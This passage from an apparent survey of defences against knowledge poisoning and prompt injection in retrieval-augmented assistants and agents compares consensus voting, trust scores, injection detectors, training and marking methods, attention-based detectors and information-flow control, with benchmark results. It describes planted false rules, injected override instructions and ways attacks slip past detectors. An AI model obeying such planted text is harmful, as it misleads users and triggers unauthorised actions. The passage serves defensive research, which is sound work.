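ReliabilityRAG keeps the separate answers but uses them to select passages:

1. The model answers from each passage separately, and the program drops passages that lead to "I don't know".
2. An NLI model compares every pair of answers. If it gives a contradiction a probability above 0.5, the program links the two passages.
3. The program finds the largest set of passages with no links between them. If several sets tie, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages.
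4. The model answers the question again from the full text of the passages in that set.

In the travel-refund case, suppose the parking note and the planted instruction both lead to the answer "I don't know". The true rule and its paraphrase then form a set of two, so the program removes the false rule, which is alone. But if the retriever had missed the paraphrase, there would be one passage on each side, and the tie-break would choose the false rule because it ranks first.

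Shen and colleagues designed the tie-break for web search, where a high rank is hard to fake because search companies have fought manipulation for decades. That reasoning doesn't apply to a store that ranks by similarity. Shen and colleagues also didn't fully test it for web search, because they reordered the Google results with a relevance model and then placed the planted passage at a chosen position.

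The fourth step also lets through errors that don't affect the answer. If a passage correctly names the finance office but gives a wrong deadline for claims, the answers don't contradict each other, so the program keeps the passage. The wrong deadline then reaches the generator.

On 500 NQ questions with GPT-4o-mini and no attack, ReliabilityRAG answered 66.0% correctly, compared with 66.6% for the undefended system and 60.4% for RobustRAG. A planted instruction in first place lowered the undefended system's accuracy to 31.2% and ReliabilityRAG's to 59.6%. ReliabilityRAG also did well on biographies because its final answer draws on whole passages. It scored 80.1 without an attack, compared with 61.2 for RobustRAG.

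Searching for the largest set takes too long with hundreds of passages, so another version draws 20 small samples, favouring highly ranked passages, and compares the answers they produce. Rank has much more influence here than it does as a tie-break. On RealtimeQA with Mistral-7B, attack success was about 1% when the planted passage ranked last of 50 and about 22% when it ranked first.

### What the guarantee assumes

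With perfect NLI and genuine passages that all agree, the largest consistent set is exactly the genuine passages whenever they outnumber the planted ones. Shen and colleagues' main theorem allows for mistakes. It assumes that at most a fifth of the k retrieved passages are planted, leaving m genuine ones. Let ε₁ be the chance that NLI wrongly finds a contradiction between two genuine answers, and ε₂ the chance that it misses one between a genuine and a planted answer. The theorem requires

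ε₁ < μ/m and ε₂ < ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)em),

where μ is a constant below 1/2, δ is a constant between 0 and 1, and e is about 2.718. For large enough k, the chance that a planted passage gets into the chosen set then falls exponentially as k grows.

The first condition gets harder to meet as the list gets longer. Even in the best case, ε₁ must be below 6.25% with 8 genuine passages and below 1.25% with 40, and retrieving more passages doesn't make the NLI model more accurate. The model in these tests scores about 91% on a standard NLI benchmark and 70% on one built from deliberately hard cases, but these scores mix several kinds of error and don't directly give ε₁ or ε₂.

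The theorem may be stricter than necessary. In simulations with ε₁ at 5% and ε₂ at 20% or 40%, planted passages almost never got into the set until about three of ten passages, or seven of twenty, were planted.

A more serious problem is that both the theorem and the simulations treat NLI errors as independent. A planted passage can join a set with seven genuine ones only if the NLI model misses all seven contradictions. If ε₂ is 40% and the errors are independent, the chance of that is 0.4⁷, or about one in 600. But genuine answers to the same question are often nearly identical, so a model that misses the contradiction with one will probably miss it with the rest. If the errors always occurred together, the chance would be 40%.

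Another experiment raises doubts about how much NLI contributes to the defence. Shen and colleagues ran Mistral-7B on 100 RealtimeQA questions and reversed each NLI result with a set probability. At 50%, the NLI results carry no information about the answers.

| Place of the planted instruction | No defence | ReliabilityRAG with coin tosses | ReliabilityRAG with normal NLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of ten | 49% | 55% | 68% |
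| Last of ten | 12% | 51% | 60% |

Shen and colleagues present this result as evidence that the method degrades gracefully. The result also suggests that most of the improvement when the instruction came last was due to something other than detecting contradictions. Choosing passages at random sometimes leaves out the planted one, and dropping the "I don't know" passages probably helps too. NLI seems to have made a bigger difference when the instruction came first, though 100 questions are too few to measure these gaps precisely.

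RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG cannot rely on a genuine majority once planted passages outnumber the useful ones. Li, Guo and Xu (2027) found in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* that this can happen even when very little of the store is planted.

### Adding the model's own knowledge

A model's existing knowledge about the question can serve as one more source to compare with the passages. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses this knowledge after a clustering stage, which splits the retrieved passages into two groups by embedding and looks for a suspiciously tight one. Before removing a group, the program checks how many words its passages share, because passages planted together overlap more than a planted and a genuine passage do. This check is meant to avoid discarding good passages when only one is planted.

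In the next stage, the model writes down what it knows about the question without looking at the retrieved text. It then compares this with the remaining passages, groups the information that agrees, and discards what seems irrelevant or contradictory. Finally, it chooses the more reliable source and answers from it. The generator does the comparison itself, without a separate NLI model, so the result depends on how well it follows its prompts. *After Retrieval, Before Generation* (2025) criticises such methods for relying on carefully designed prompts to judge consistency.

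With one passage planted by PoisonedRAG and Mistral-Nemo-12B as the generator, the comparison stage did most of the work:

| Benchmark | Attack success with no defence | Clustering only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 68% | 54% | 13% |
| NQ | 51% | 40% | 11% |
| MS-MARCO | 43% | 44% | 12% |

These results support the claim that comparing content can deal with a lone planted passage, which clustering usually can't.

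*SeCon-RAG* (2025) orders its stages similarly but uses a different clustering rule. It groups the documents in the store and removes those too close to the centre of their group. Like CleanBase, it could therefore remove genuine documents with standard wording. During inference, a conflict filter uses semantic information extracted from the text to remove remaining contradictions.

### A trust score built from several signals

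Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, combine NLI with other warning signs in what they call an evaluation agent. It is a program that sits between the retriever and the final decision to trust an answer. For each document, it looks for five signs of poisoning:

- phrases typical of injected instructions or added contradictions
- odd formatting, such as too many capitals or repeated text
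- a contradiction between the document's first and second halves
- a contradiction with another retrieved document
- an embedding far from the average of the retrieved documents

These produce an estimated probability of poisoning, P. After the generator has answered, NLI tests whether the documents support the answer, which gives a factuality score F. Agreement among the documents gives a consistency score C. The trust score is

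T = 0.4F + 0.35C + 0.25(1 − P),

and the program rejects anything below 0.5. On its own, this formula would accept a context that was certain to be poisoned if F and C were both 1, because T would be 0.75. When P exceeds 0.7, the program therefore multiplies T by a factor that falls from 1 to 0.6, which brings this example down to 0.45.

The main test used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer wrongly, with Llama 3.3 70B as the generator. In each run of 100 samples, 15 had a poisoned source document. The headline accuracy of 91% came from a run with mixed attacks, where the agent caught 6 of the 15 and raised no false alarms. An agent that accepted everything would have been 85% accurate. Giri and colleagues also tested a store of 40 secure-coding rules, where 12 of 80 samples were poisoned.

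| Change to the document | Caught on TruthfulQA | Caught on coding rules |
|---|---|---|
| Adds an instruction to override the text | 15 of 15 | 12 of 12 |
| Adds a contradicting statement | 8 of 15 | 0 of 12 |
| Adds false qualifications or hedges | 3 of 15 | 0 of 12 |
| Replaces a name or number | 0 of 15 | 7 of 12 |
| A mixture of these | 6 of 15 | 1 of 12 |

Fixed rules generated all four types of change, and two of those types append text that the phrase detector looks for. The perfect score on instructions is therefore weak evidence about instructions with unusual wording. The replaced names are closer to the false facilities rule, and the agent missed all of them on TruthfulQA. It had little to compare them with, because each question had only one source document and the other retrieved documents usually concerned different questions. The coding rules overlap more, which may be why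 the agent caught 7 replacements there, but it also raised 17 false alarms.

Giri and colleagues counted a poisoned document as missed even if the retriever never returned it, so the agent's true detection rates may be higher than reported. They didn't measure whether the generator repeated the false information.

On its own, the factuality score (F) caught none of the poisoned samples in the mixed test. F measures whether the answer is faithful to its sources, so it goes up when the generator repeats a false claim from a planted document. The five warning signs alone caught 8 of the 15 poisoned samples with 2 false alarms. Adding F and C removed the false alarms but also lost two correct detections.

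### When NLI misreads a text

Giri and colleagues report that their NLI model, bart-large-mnli, gave contradiction a probability of around 0.99 both for real contradictions and for unrelated text. In the travel-refund example, it might label the parking note as contradicting the finance rule. They therefore left contradiction out of F and used only support.

Hedged openings such as "Based on the provided context" also cause errors, because they lower the support score even when the answer is correct. Qwen 3.5 35B tends to write this way, and with its answers the agent raised more than 20 false alarms on 85 clean samples. Overall accuracy fell to 71%, worse than accepting everything. Using a separate cutoff for each generator raised Qwen's accuracy from 65.5% to 74.5% on a different set of samples, but an operator would need trusted examples to set each cutoff.

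Length is also a problem, since most NLI models learn from pairs of sentences. If nineteen of the twenty claims on a handbook page agree with another page and one doesn't, a single label for the two pages can't show both. The documents in Giri and colleagues' benchmark tests were only 20 to 40 words long, so the results don't show how the agent would handle real pages. Very short texts also caused problems. On FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, about 70% of factuality scores were inconclusive when the agent checked bare claims of 8 to 12 words. Even after Giri and colleagues lengthened the claims, the agent was only 73% accurate, 12 points lower than if it had accepted everything.

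ReliabilityRAG avoids some of these problems by comparing short answers to the same question instead of whole passages, and by removing passages that don't answer the question. This suits factual questions with brief answers, but is less suited to a question such as "How do travel refunds work?", where each answer may be a paragraph containing several claims.

### When the dissenting passage is right

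Suppose the company moves refund approval from finance to a new travel office. The store now contains one memo with the new rule and four handbook pages with the old one. Four of the five separate answers are "finance", so RobustRAG answers "finance" and ReliabilityRAG removes the memo. Voting can't distinguish a correct update from a lone planted passage. The certificate makes this worse because it guarantees that no single passage can change the answer, even one that should.

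Favouring the model's own knowledge would be no better here, since that knowledge is usually even older. *TruthfulRAG* (2025), which uses knowledge graphs to resolve factual conflicts, reports results on four datasets of knowledge-intensive questions, including one where answers quickly go out of date. The small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 18.9% without retrieval and 68.8% with ordinary retrieval. A check that favoured the model's own knowledge would therefore have been wrong most of the time, though the gap would probably be smaller on everyday questions because these datasets were built around conflicts.

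One reply is to report the disagreement instead of settling it. CARE-RAG, the system in *Rethinking All Evidence* (2025), gives the generator a conflict report along with all the evidence. In the refund case, the generator could tell the employee that the sources disagree and, if the newer memo is dated, point to it. But this also leaves any planted passage in the prompt. In Zou and colleagues' experiments, one planted passage was often enough to mislead the model, though their prompt didn't warn it of a conflict.

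### When the model doesn't know the answer

Comparing passages with the model's knowledge works worst on the questions for which people most need retrieval. Li and colleagues note that signals of what a model already knows are least informative when the model lacks the answer. For example, a model that has never seen a company's policies can only guess who approves refunds. It may guess finance, because many companies work that way. If this company's rule names the facilities office instead, the guess will count against the true passage.

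TrustRAG's results on NQ don't address this problem. Mistral-Nemo-12B was 70% accurate without retrieval and 69% accurate with it, so a defence could have ignored every passage without lowering accuracy. HotpotQA is a better test because retrieval raised accuracy from 57% to 78%. TrustRAG kept all of that gain when there was no attack and was still 74% accurate with one planted passage, so it must have been using the retrieved text as well as the model's memory.

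That is a point in its favour, but the model could already answer more than half of the HotpotQA questions before retrieval. With a private store, it may be unable to answer any questions in advance, so the passages can only be compared with each other. If a fact appears in only one policy document, or in one note that an agent saved months ago, there is nothing to compare it with.

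## Third view: ask a model or read its internal signals

A planted passage does harm only if it changes what the generator writes, and similarity scores don't measure that. Supporters of the third view therefore look for evidence in a language model, such as how it responds to a suspicious text or what it computes while writing an answer.

*Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case for reading a model's internal signals. If one planted passage among ten changes the answer, it must have influenced the generator more than the nine genuine ones did. The attacker can make the passage fluent and free of instructions, but can't remove its influence without making the attack fail. A lone planted passage, which cluster checks miss, should therefore be the easiest to find this way.

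Many existing defences look for something narrower, namely instructions hidden in data.

### Detectors that look for instructions

Meta's PromptGuard is a classifier trained on labelled examples of attacks and harmless text. It reads one text at a time and labels it as an attack or as harmless.

*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) detects injected instructions by testing whether a model follows them. It tells a detection model to repeat a random seven-character key and ignore the text that follows. If that text contains an instruction and the model follows it, the key usually doesn't appear in the output, so *DataSentinel* flags any text for which the key is missing.

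An ordinary model resists some injections and still repeats the key, so Liu and colleagues fine-tune the detection model to be easier to hijack. Training alternates between two steps. First, an optimiser searches for wording that makes an injection work on the application's model while the detection model still repeats the key. Then the detection model learns to omit the key on those samples and repeat it on clean ones. In tests with seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarisation, DataSentinel raised almost no false alarms and missed at most 7% of injections from existing attacks.

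Liu and colleagues also found that DataSentinel is less effective when the attacker's task is the same as the user's, because the attacker then needs only misleading data. Knowledge poisoning is such a case, since the employee wants to know who approves refunds and the false rule answers that question.

### How the detectors perform on poisoned stores

Jin and colleagues ran both detectors on the six stores and nine attacks they used for CleanBase, their search for cliques of similar documents. The table gives averages over the six stores for four of the attacks.

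| | PromptGuard | DataSentinel | CleanBase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless documents flagged | 27.9% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Missed: naive instructions | 0.0% | 69.8% | 0.0% |
| Missed: combined instructions | 0.0% | 19.0% | 0.0% |
| Missed: black-box PoisonedRAG | 35.6% | 98.4% | 5.7% |
| Missed: white-box PoisonedRAG | 44.8% | 97.2% | 34.2% |

DataSentinel missed nearly all the PoisonedRAG texts because a false claim contains no instruction for the detection model to follow. On NQ, it flagged 0.8% of the black-box texts and 0.7% of the harmless documents, so a flag was almost no evidence that a text was poisoned.

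DataSentinel's poor result on the naive attack has a different explanation, since those texts do contain an instruction. That instruction only specifies what to output when someone asks the targeted question. DataSentinel's prompt is a request for a key, so the detection model probably doesn't follow the injected instruction. The combined attack also includes a command to ignore earlier instructions, which conflicts with repeating the key regardless of the question.

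PromptGuard catches more of the black-box PoisonedRAG texts, almost two thirds, but it also flags a lot of harmless text. On HotpotQA, it caught all of these planted texts but also flagged 57.5% of the harmless documents. On ArguAna, a store of debate arguments, it flagged 0.2% of the planted texts and 6.2% of the harmless ones, so a flagged document was less likely to be planted than an unflagged one. On NQ, a PromptGuard flag multiplies the odds that a document is planted by about 2.7, compared with about 50 for a CleanBase flag.

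Deleting everything PromptGuard flagged cut the average success of black-box PoisonedRAG attacks from 52.7% to 18.5%. With DataSentinel, attack success was still 52.0%. Filtering with PromptGuard also removed useful evidence, and the share of ordinary HotpotQA questions for which the retriever found a relevant document fell from 81.0% to 65.2%.

Jinyuan Jia and Neil Gong worked on both CleanBase and DataSentinel, so unfamiliarity with the tool probably doesn't explain DataSentinel's poor results. A fairer explanation is that the test used these detectors for a task they weren't designed for.

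Other researchers have found mixed results even on instructions. *AlignSentinel* (2026) reports that PromptGuard often missed almost all harmful instructions in direct injections, which arrive in the user's own input, while DataSentinel flagged far too many harmless inputs. DataSentinel did better on injections hidden in data but still failed in some domains, including coding. The paper's own detector, also called AlignSentinel, learns from patterns in a model's attention and tries to separate instructions that conflict with the task from those that agree with it. This distinction matters for a staff manual, which contains many legitimate commands.

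### Training the generator to ignore instructions in data

Instead of detecting an injection, a developer can train the generator to ignore it. *StruQ* (2024) introduced structured queries, in which software puts the user's command and the untrusted data into separate fields. *LocalAlign* (2026) explains that reserved tokens mark the two fields and that training teaches the model to follow only the command field.

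*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) adds a separate input role for untrusted data and trains the model on pairs of answers. Each training example combines an ordinary task, such as giving a recipe for an omelette, with an unrelated question inserted into the data, such as one about the origins of yoga. The model learns to prefer the recipe over the answer about yoga. It writes both answers itself before this training begins, so that it learns to resist injections without changing its style.

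The position of the inserted question strongly affected the results. The earlier SecAlign always put it at the end of the data, which taught models to ignore whatever instruction came last. When Chen and colleagues kept that placement, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model often ignored the user and completed only 15.5% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. When they put about half of the inserted questions at the start, the model completed 84.5% of the tasks, and attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the original model. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) tests defences on harmless prompts to look for similar shortcuts.

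Long documents are a serious weakness. In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign on synthetic research papers, each thousands of tokens long and containing an instruction to give the paper a high rating. Attack success rates against the model were close to 0% on earlier benchmarks, but the combined attack succeeded every time on these papers. This is probably because earlier benchmarks used inputs of tens to a few hundred tokens, and an instruction is a much smaller part of a whole paper.

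On Jin and colleagues' poisoned stores, Meta SecAlign reduced the average success rate of the nine attacks from 69.9% to 38.5% without noticeably lowering answer quality. It helped less against black-box PoisonedRAG, whose success rate fell from 52.7% to 39.8% on average and from 97% to 83% on HotpotQA. Separating commands from data can't help the model decide which data to believe. The true and false refund rules, for example, arrive in the same field, and neither is a command.

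### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting aims for the same separation without retraining the model. The simplest version in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) puts symbols before and after the untrusted text and uses the system prompt to tell the model never to obey instructions between them. A stronger version, called datamarking, inserts a special token throughout the text to mark every part of it as untrusted.

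*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google, describes a version that inserts a marker every eight characters into the sender, subject and body of an e-mail. Tests with different settings showed that the markers worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the attacker's trigger phrases. The defense therefore seems to depend more on garbling the instruction than on helping the model identify where the text came from.

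A false claim has no trigger phrase to break up. The operator also can't tell the generator to ignore the content of marked passages, because the answer depends on that content.

Spotlighting and Meta SecAlign seem to do little harm to normal use. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports AgentDojo results for a small Qwen model with no attack. The percentages work out to 60 of 97 tasks completed with no defence, 56 with spotlighting and 63 with Meta SecAlign, and differences this small could be chance. All of these methods assume that the software can identify untrusted text in advance, as Chen and colleagues state explicitly.

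### Asking a model for a verdict

An operator can also ask a language model whether the retrieved passages contain planted text. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Context Bites*, using four open models on three benchmarks whose questions require several documents to answer. Qwen2.5-7B did well, with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.85. The larger Qwen2.5-14B scored between 0.63 and 0.73, while Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-30B were barely better than chance.

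Ren and colleagues suggest that larger models may trust retrieved text more because of their extensive training to follow instructions. Four models are weak evidence for such a trend, and none is close to the strongest models of 2026. A simpler explanation for the low scores is that Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-30B may have called almost every sample poisoned. Their F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall) were 0.68 to 0.70, and a judge that called every sample poisoned would score 0.67, since half the samples were.

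Warning the generator takes less compute than asking for a separate verdict. Choudhary and colleagues tested prompts that told the model some passages might be misleading. On multiple-choice RealtimeQA, the warning lowered PoisonedRAG's success rate from 25.0% to 23.6% with GPT-4o but raised it from 27.6% to 29.4% with Llama 2. It helped more in one test against planted instructions, where the attack's success rate with GPT-4o on the free-text version fell from 33.4% to 15.0%.

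The generator's confidence in its answer doesn't help detect poisoned context either. Ren and colleagues generated ten answers per question and found that when the context was poisoned, the model assigned higher probabilities to its words and the answers agreed more closely with one another. A check that flags low confidence or varying answers would therefore tend to pass the poisoned cases.

### Measuring each passage's share of attention

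Attention is a more direct way to estimate a passage's influence. For each token a generator writes, it assigns weights to all the earlier tokens, and these weights determine how much information it takes from each one. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that attention doesn't prove that a token caused the answer, but they use it as a cheap approximation. Their filter works as follows:

1. The model writes an answer from all the passages, and the program averages the attention weights across the network.
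2. For each passage, the program adds up the weights that the answer gave to its most-attended tokens (the top five, the top ten or all of them). It then converts the sums into percentages of the total.
3. If the variance of these percentages is above 26.2, the program removes the passage with the highest percentage and repeats the process. It stops when the variance is low enough or when it has removed the largest number of passages it assumes an attacker could plant.

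If ten passages each get 10%, the variance is 0. It exceeds the threshold once one passage gets about 25% and the other nine split the rest equally. Choudhary and colleagues chose the threshold using clean questions, so the filter needs no examples of attacks.

The main tests had one planted passage among ten. On RealtimeQA with Llama 2, the filter using all tokens cut the success rate of planted instructions from 88% to 5% and raised accuracy from 6% to 60%. GPT-4o's attention weights aren't public, so the filter used Mistral-7B's instead. In this setup, it cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 27% to 9%, but accuracy without an attack fell from 70% to 63%.

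RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each passage separately, had a slightly lower attack success rate in that GPT-4o test, at 4%. Across 30 combinations of model, benchmark and attack, RobustRAG's keyword method had lower attack success in 23, but the filter was more accurate in 17. The filter also keeps the passages together, so the generator can still combine them.

### The distinguishability game

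Choudhary and colleagues define stealth through a game. An arbiter picks a question and prepares two sets of retrieved passages, one clean and one containing the attacker's passages. The defender sees both in random order and has to say which is poisoned. Guessing wins half the time, so the defender's advantage is

|P(win) − 1/2|.

An attack is τ-stealthy if no defender with realistic computing power has an advantage greater than τ. A perfectly stealthy attack would have τ = 0, so no such defender could do better than guessing.

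Among attacks that had fooled the undefended system, a defender who always picked the set with the higher variance won 78% of the time on average, an advantage of 0.28 over guessing. An operator has a harder task than this defender because she sees only one set of passages and has no clean copy to compare it with. In that setting, the filter removed the planted passage in 86% of successful attacks, but it also removed a passage on 24% of clean questions.

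Some of the signal may come from the length of the planted passages. To simulate a strong attacker, Choudhary and colleagues repeated the false claim in each PoisonedRAG passage, making it about twice as long as a genuine one. A longer passage receives more total attention when all its tokens are counted. Averaged over four models and three benchmarks, the defender won 82% of the PoisonedRAG games when counting all tokens but only 67% when counting the top five. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the passages with planted instructions were no longer than genuine ones, and the defender still won 86% of those games when counting only the top five tokens.

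If the influence argument is right, an attacker can't avoid detection without making the attack less effective. Small tests partly support this. Choudhary and colleagues optimised planted passages against the filter, with full access to the model and the other passages, and their attack succeeded on at most 35% of the 20 questions in any one test. Each question took about two to five hours of computing.

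### The attention-collapse detector

Ren and colleagues deal with the length problem by dividing each document's attention by its number of tokens. They then convert the results into shares w₁ to w_K that add up to 1 and compute the entropy,

H = −Σ wₖ log wₖ,

which is high when attention is spread evenly and low when it is concentrated. With five documents and natural logarithms, equal shares give 1.61. If one document gets 60% and the others 10% each, the entropy falls to 1.23. Ren and colleagues call this drop attention collapse. Their detector, D-SCAN, is a linear classifier that learns from the entropy, variance and density of attention over documents and over single tokens.

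In the tests, Llama-3.1-8B received five Wikipedia documents per question. For the poisoned samples, Ren and colleagues replaced two of these with PoisonedRAG texts. The comparison includes *RevPRAG* (2024), an earlier detector that looks for patterns in the generator's activations, the numbers it computes while writing.

| AUROC | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-SCAN, ten answers per question | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
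| D-SCAN, one answer per question | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| RevPRAG | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

D-SCAN also detected planted texts when the generator hadn't given the attacker's answer, so it could warn an operator before an attack succeeds. But generating ten answers to every question takes a lot of compute, and with one answer, D-SCAN was only slightly better than prompting Qwen2.5-7B for a judgment. The training and test samples also came from the same attack, so these scores don't measure how well D-SCAN would detect a new attack.

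### Reading a reranker's activations

Some RAG systems use a second model, called a reranker, to reorder the retrieved passages. A common type, the cross-encoder, processes the question and a passage together, whereas a retriever embeds them separately. *Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals* (Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues, 2026) presents CEG-RAG, a system that checks the cross-encoder's activations for signs of poisoning.

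CEG-RAG uses multi-instance learning, in which the training labels apply to whole groups of examples. Here, a group is the set of passages retrieved for a question. The detector learns to recognise a poisoned set and to identify the passages responsible. It then replaces the suspicious passages before they reach the generator, so the prompt stays the same length.

On MS MARCO, NQ and HotpotQA, CEG-RAG detected more than 85% of the poisoned sets and located more than 88.4% of the planted passages. Moradi and colleagues describe the false positive rate as very low and report that attack success fell by an average of 88.7%. CEG-RAG needs access only to the reranker, so an operator can run it with a closed generator.

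However, the influence argument doesn't apply to CEG-RAG, because a reranker scores how well a passage matches the question and doesn't help write the answer. CEG-RAG must rely on something else that planted passages have in common, and an attacker may be able to change that without weakening the attack. The reported results come from one poisoning attack, so they don't show whether an attacker could do this.

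The same problem arises, less severely, when Mistral-7B substitutes for GPT-4o. This shows which passage gets Mistral's attention, but an attack only has to influence GPT-4o to succeed.

### When the decisive passage is true

A passage can dominate an answer because it is the only one with the relevant information. If the office assistant retrieves one true rule about travel refunds and nine notes about other matters, a good generator should concentrate on the rule, and the attention filter could then remove the only useful passage.

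Choudhary and colleagues recognise this risk. They assume that planted passages are a minority, that the genuine passages agree on the answer and that at least two of them support it. Those conditions are more likely to hold for Google results about a news story than for a private store. With no attack, the version that counts five tokens lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on NQ from 59% to 43% when the passages came from Wikipedia instead of Google. The version that counts all tokens caused no loss in the same test, so the damage depends heavily on how the filter measures attention.

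Ren and colleagues' benchmarks avoid much of this problem because their questions need facts from several documents. Attention to clean documents should therefore be spread out, so concentrated attention looks suspicious. But many workplace questions need only one sentence from one document. To test whether D-SCAN can handle them, researchers would need clean samples in which a single document holds the answer.

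The filter can also fail in the opposite direction when planted passages form a majority. Choudhary and colleagues note that several of these passages then attract attention at once, which lowers the variance. The attack then looks like healthy agreement. By the same measure, a correct new memo that gets more attention than four outdated handbook pages looks like an attack.

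## Fourth view: trust the origin of a text, not its content

The attacker who planted the false facilities rule chose its wording, so they could match the employee's question, imitate the handbook's style and leave out anything that looks like an instruction. But if they can write only to a page that every employee can edit, they can't put the rule in the finance office's own folder. Supporters of the fourth view therefore want software to base a text's permissions on the channel it came through.

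Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, describe content inspection as an arms race in which attackers find a way around each new detector and no detector guarantees anything. A rule based on origin can't identify false text, but it can guarantee that text from an untrusted source never triggers a payment or deletes a file, even if the model accepts the text as true.

### Labels and how they spread

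Such rules are based on information-flow control, which computer scientists developed in the 1970s for ordinary programs. Software labels each piece of data, works out the label of anything derived from it, and checks the labels before taking an action.

An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted. Anything derived from several inputs gets the lowest label among them, so combining trusted and untrusted data produces untrusted data. If an assistant summarises four handbook pages and one public web page, the summary is untrusted, even if the web page had no effect on it. Software can't reliably determine which inputs affected a model's output, so it treats the output as derived from all of them.

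A confidentiality label lists who may read the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which users A, B and C may read one document and users B, C and D may read another. Only B and C may read a text derived from both.

Costa and colleagues' software checks two policies before a tool call. A consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the decision to take it came from trusted data. Information may leave the system only if every recipient has permission to read it. Suppose a user asks for a summary of recent e-mails, and one e-mail contains an order to forward the top message to a stranger. The model may obey, but its request to send the message carries the e-mail's untrusted label, so the software blocks the request.

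An agent under these policies often could not act on anything it had read, so designers add controlled exceptions. One is endorsement, in which someone with authority changes a label from untrusted to trusted. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) give the example of an e-mail that lists ten tasks, which the user can endorse once instead of approving ten separate actions. However, the user has to read the e-mail and judge whether it is safe, which brings back a content check.

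### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

An ordinary agent reads everything into one prompt, so a single untrusted e-mail causes the whole prompt to be labeled untrusted, and the software then blocks every consequential action. The dual-LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, avoids this by using two models. A planner sees only trusted text and chooses the actions, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't call tools.

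In CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025), a planner turns the user's request into a short Python program. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its sources and permitted readers (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). A policy uses these tags to allow or deny each tool call. Untrusted data can affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add steps that the planner didn't write.

FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, plans one step at a time. When a tool returns data that would lower the label of the planner's prompt, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or have the quarantined model extract information from it. The planner can also open the variable, but its prompt then becomes untrusted.

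FIDES can make an exception for very short answers. If the planner's next step depends on whether an e-mail contains a meeting request, the quarantined model can return only "true" or "false". An attacker might flip that answer, but can't fit an instruction into it.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the benchmark for agents that use tools. By their manual count, 152 attacks succeeded against the undefended agent and none with policy checks on. The table gives the share of tasks completed without an attack.

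| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Policy checks without hidden variables | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Better models can recover some of this loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, because o1 handled the variables better. But many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

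### What the protection costs

Garby and colleagues report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves its success on AgentDojo's banking tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reran CaMeL on the whole benchmark. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The rerun used an adapter to connect CaMeL to the benchmark, which may have lowered CaMeL's score.

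These systems also use more compute. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent for the median AgentDojo task. For agents that operate a computer's screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports a token overhead of 1.88× for a CaMeL-type design and 29.6× for a FIDES-type one. The FIDES-type planner uses more tokens because it rereads the full history at every step.

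Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that such defences can lower task completion by up to 30%, but argue that the usual comparison is unfair. Real products often ask a person to approve consequential actions, and benchmarks don't count those approvals against the undefended agent. With o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, an agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks without human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for Prudentia, a version that tells the planner about the policies. This is a strong argument for companies that already require approvals, but a company that lets its agents act freely would still see fewer tasks completed.

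### When the answer itself does the harm

CaMeL and FIDES check tool calls, but a RAG system often produces only text. If the office assistant tells an employee that the facilities office approves refunds, it has called no tool and broken no policy. Costa and colleagues treat responses to the user as inconsequential by default. They also note that a planted instruction could make the quarantined model return an empty summary, which the agent would then send on.

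Cordon-MAS applies the same separation to answers. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon-MAS*, start from the principle that the model writing the final answer must never read untrusted text. Their system has four parts:

1. An Extractor reads the retrieved documents and turns them into short factual claims.
2. An Auditor compares the claims without seeing the documents, and rejects risky ones.
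3. A Gate decides whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question.
4. A Synthesizer writes the answer from those claims alone.

The Auditor computes a claim's risk as

R = I(1 − S),

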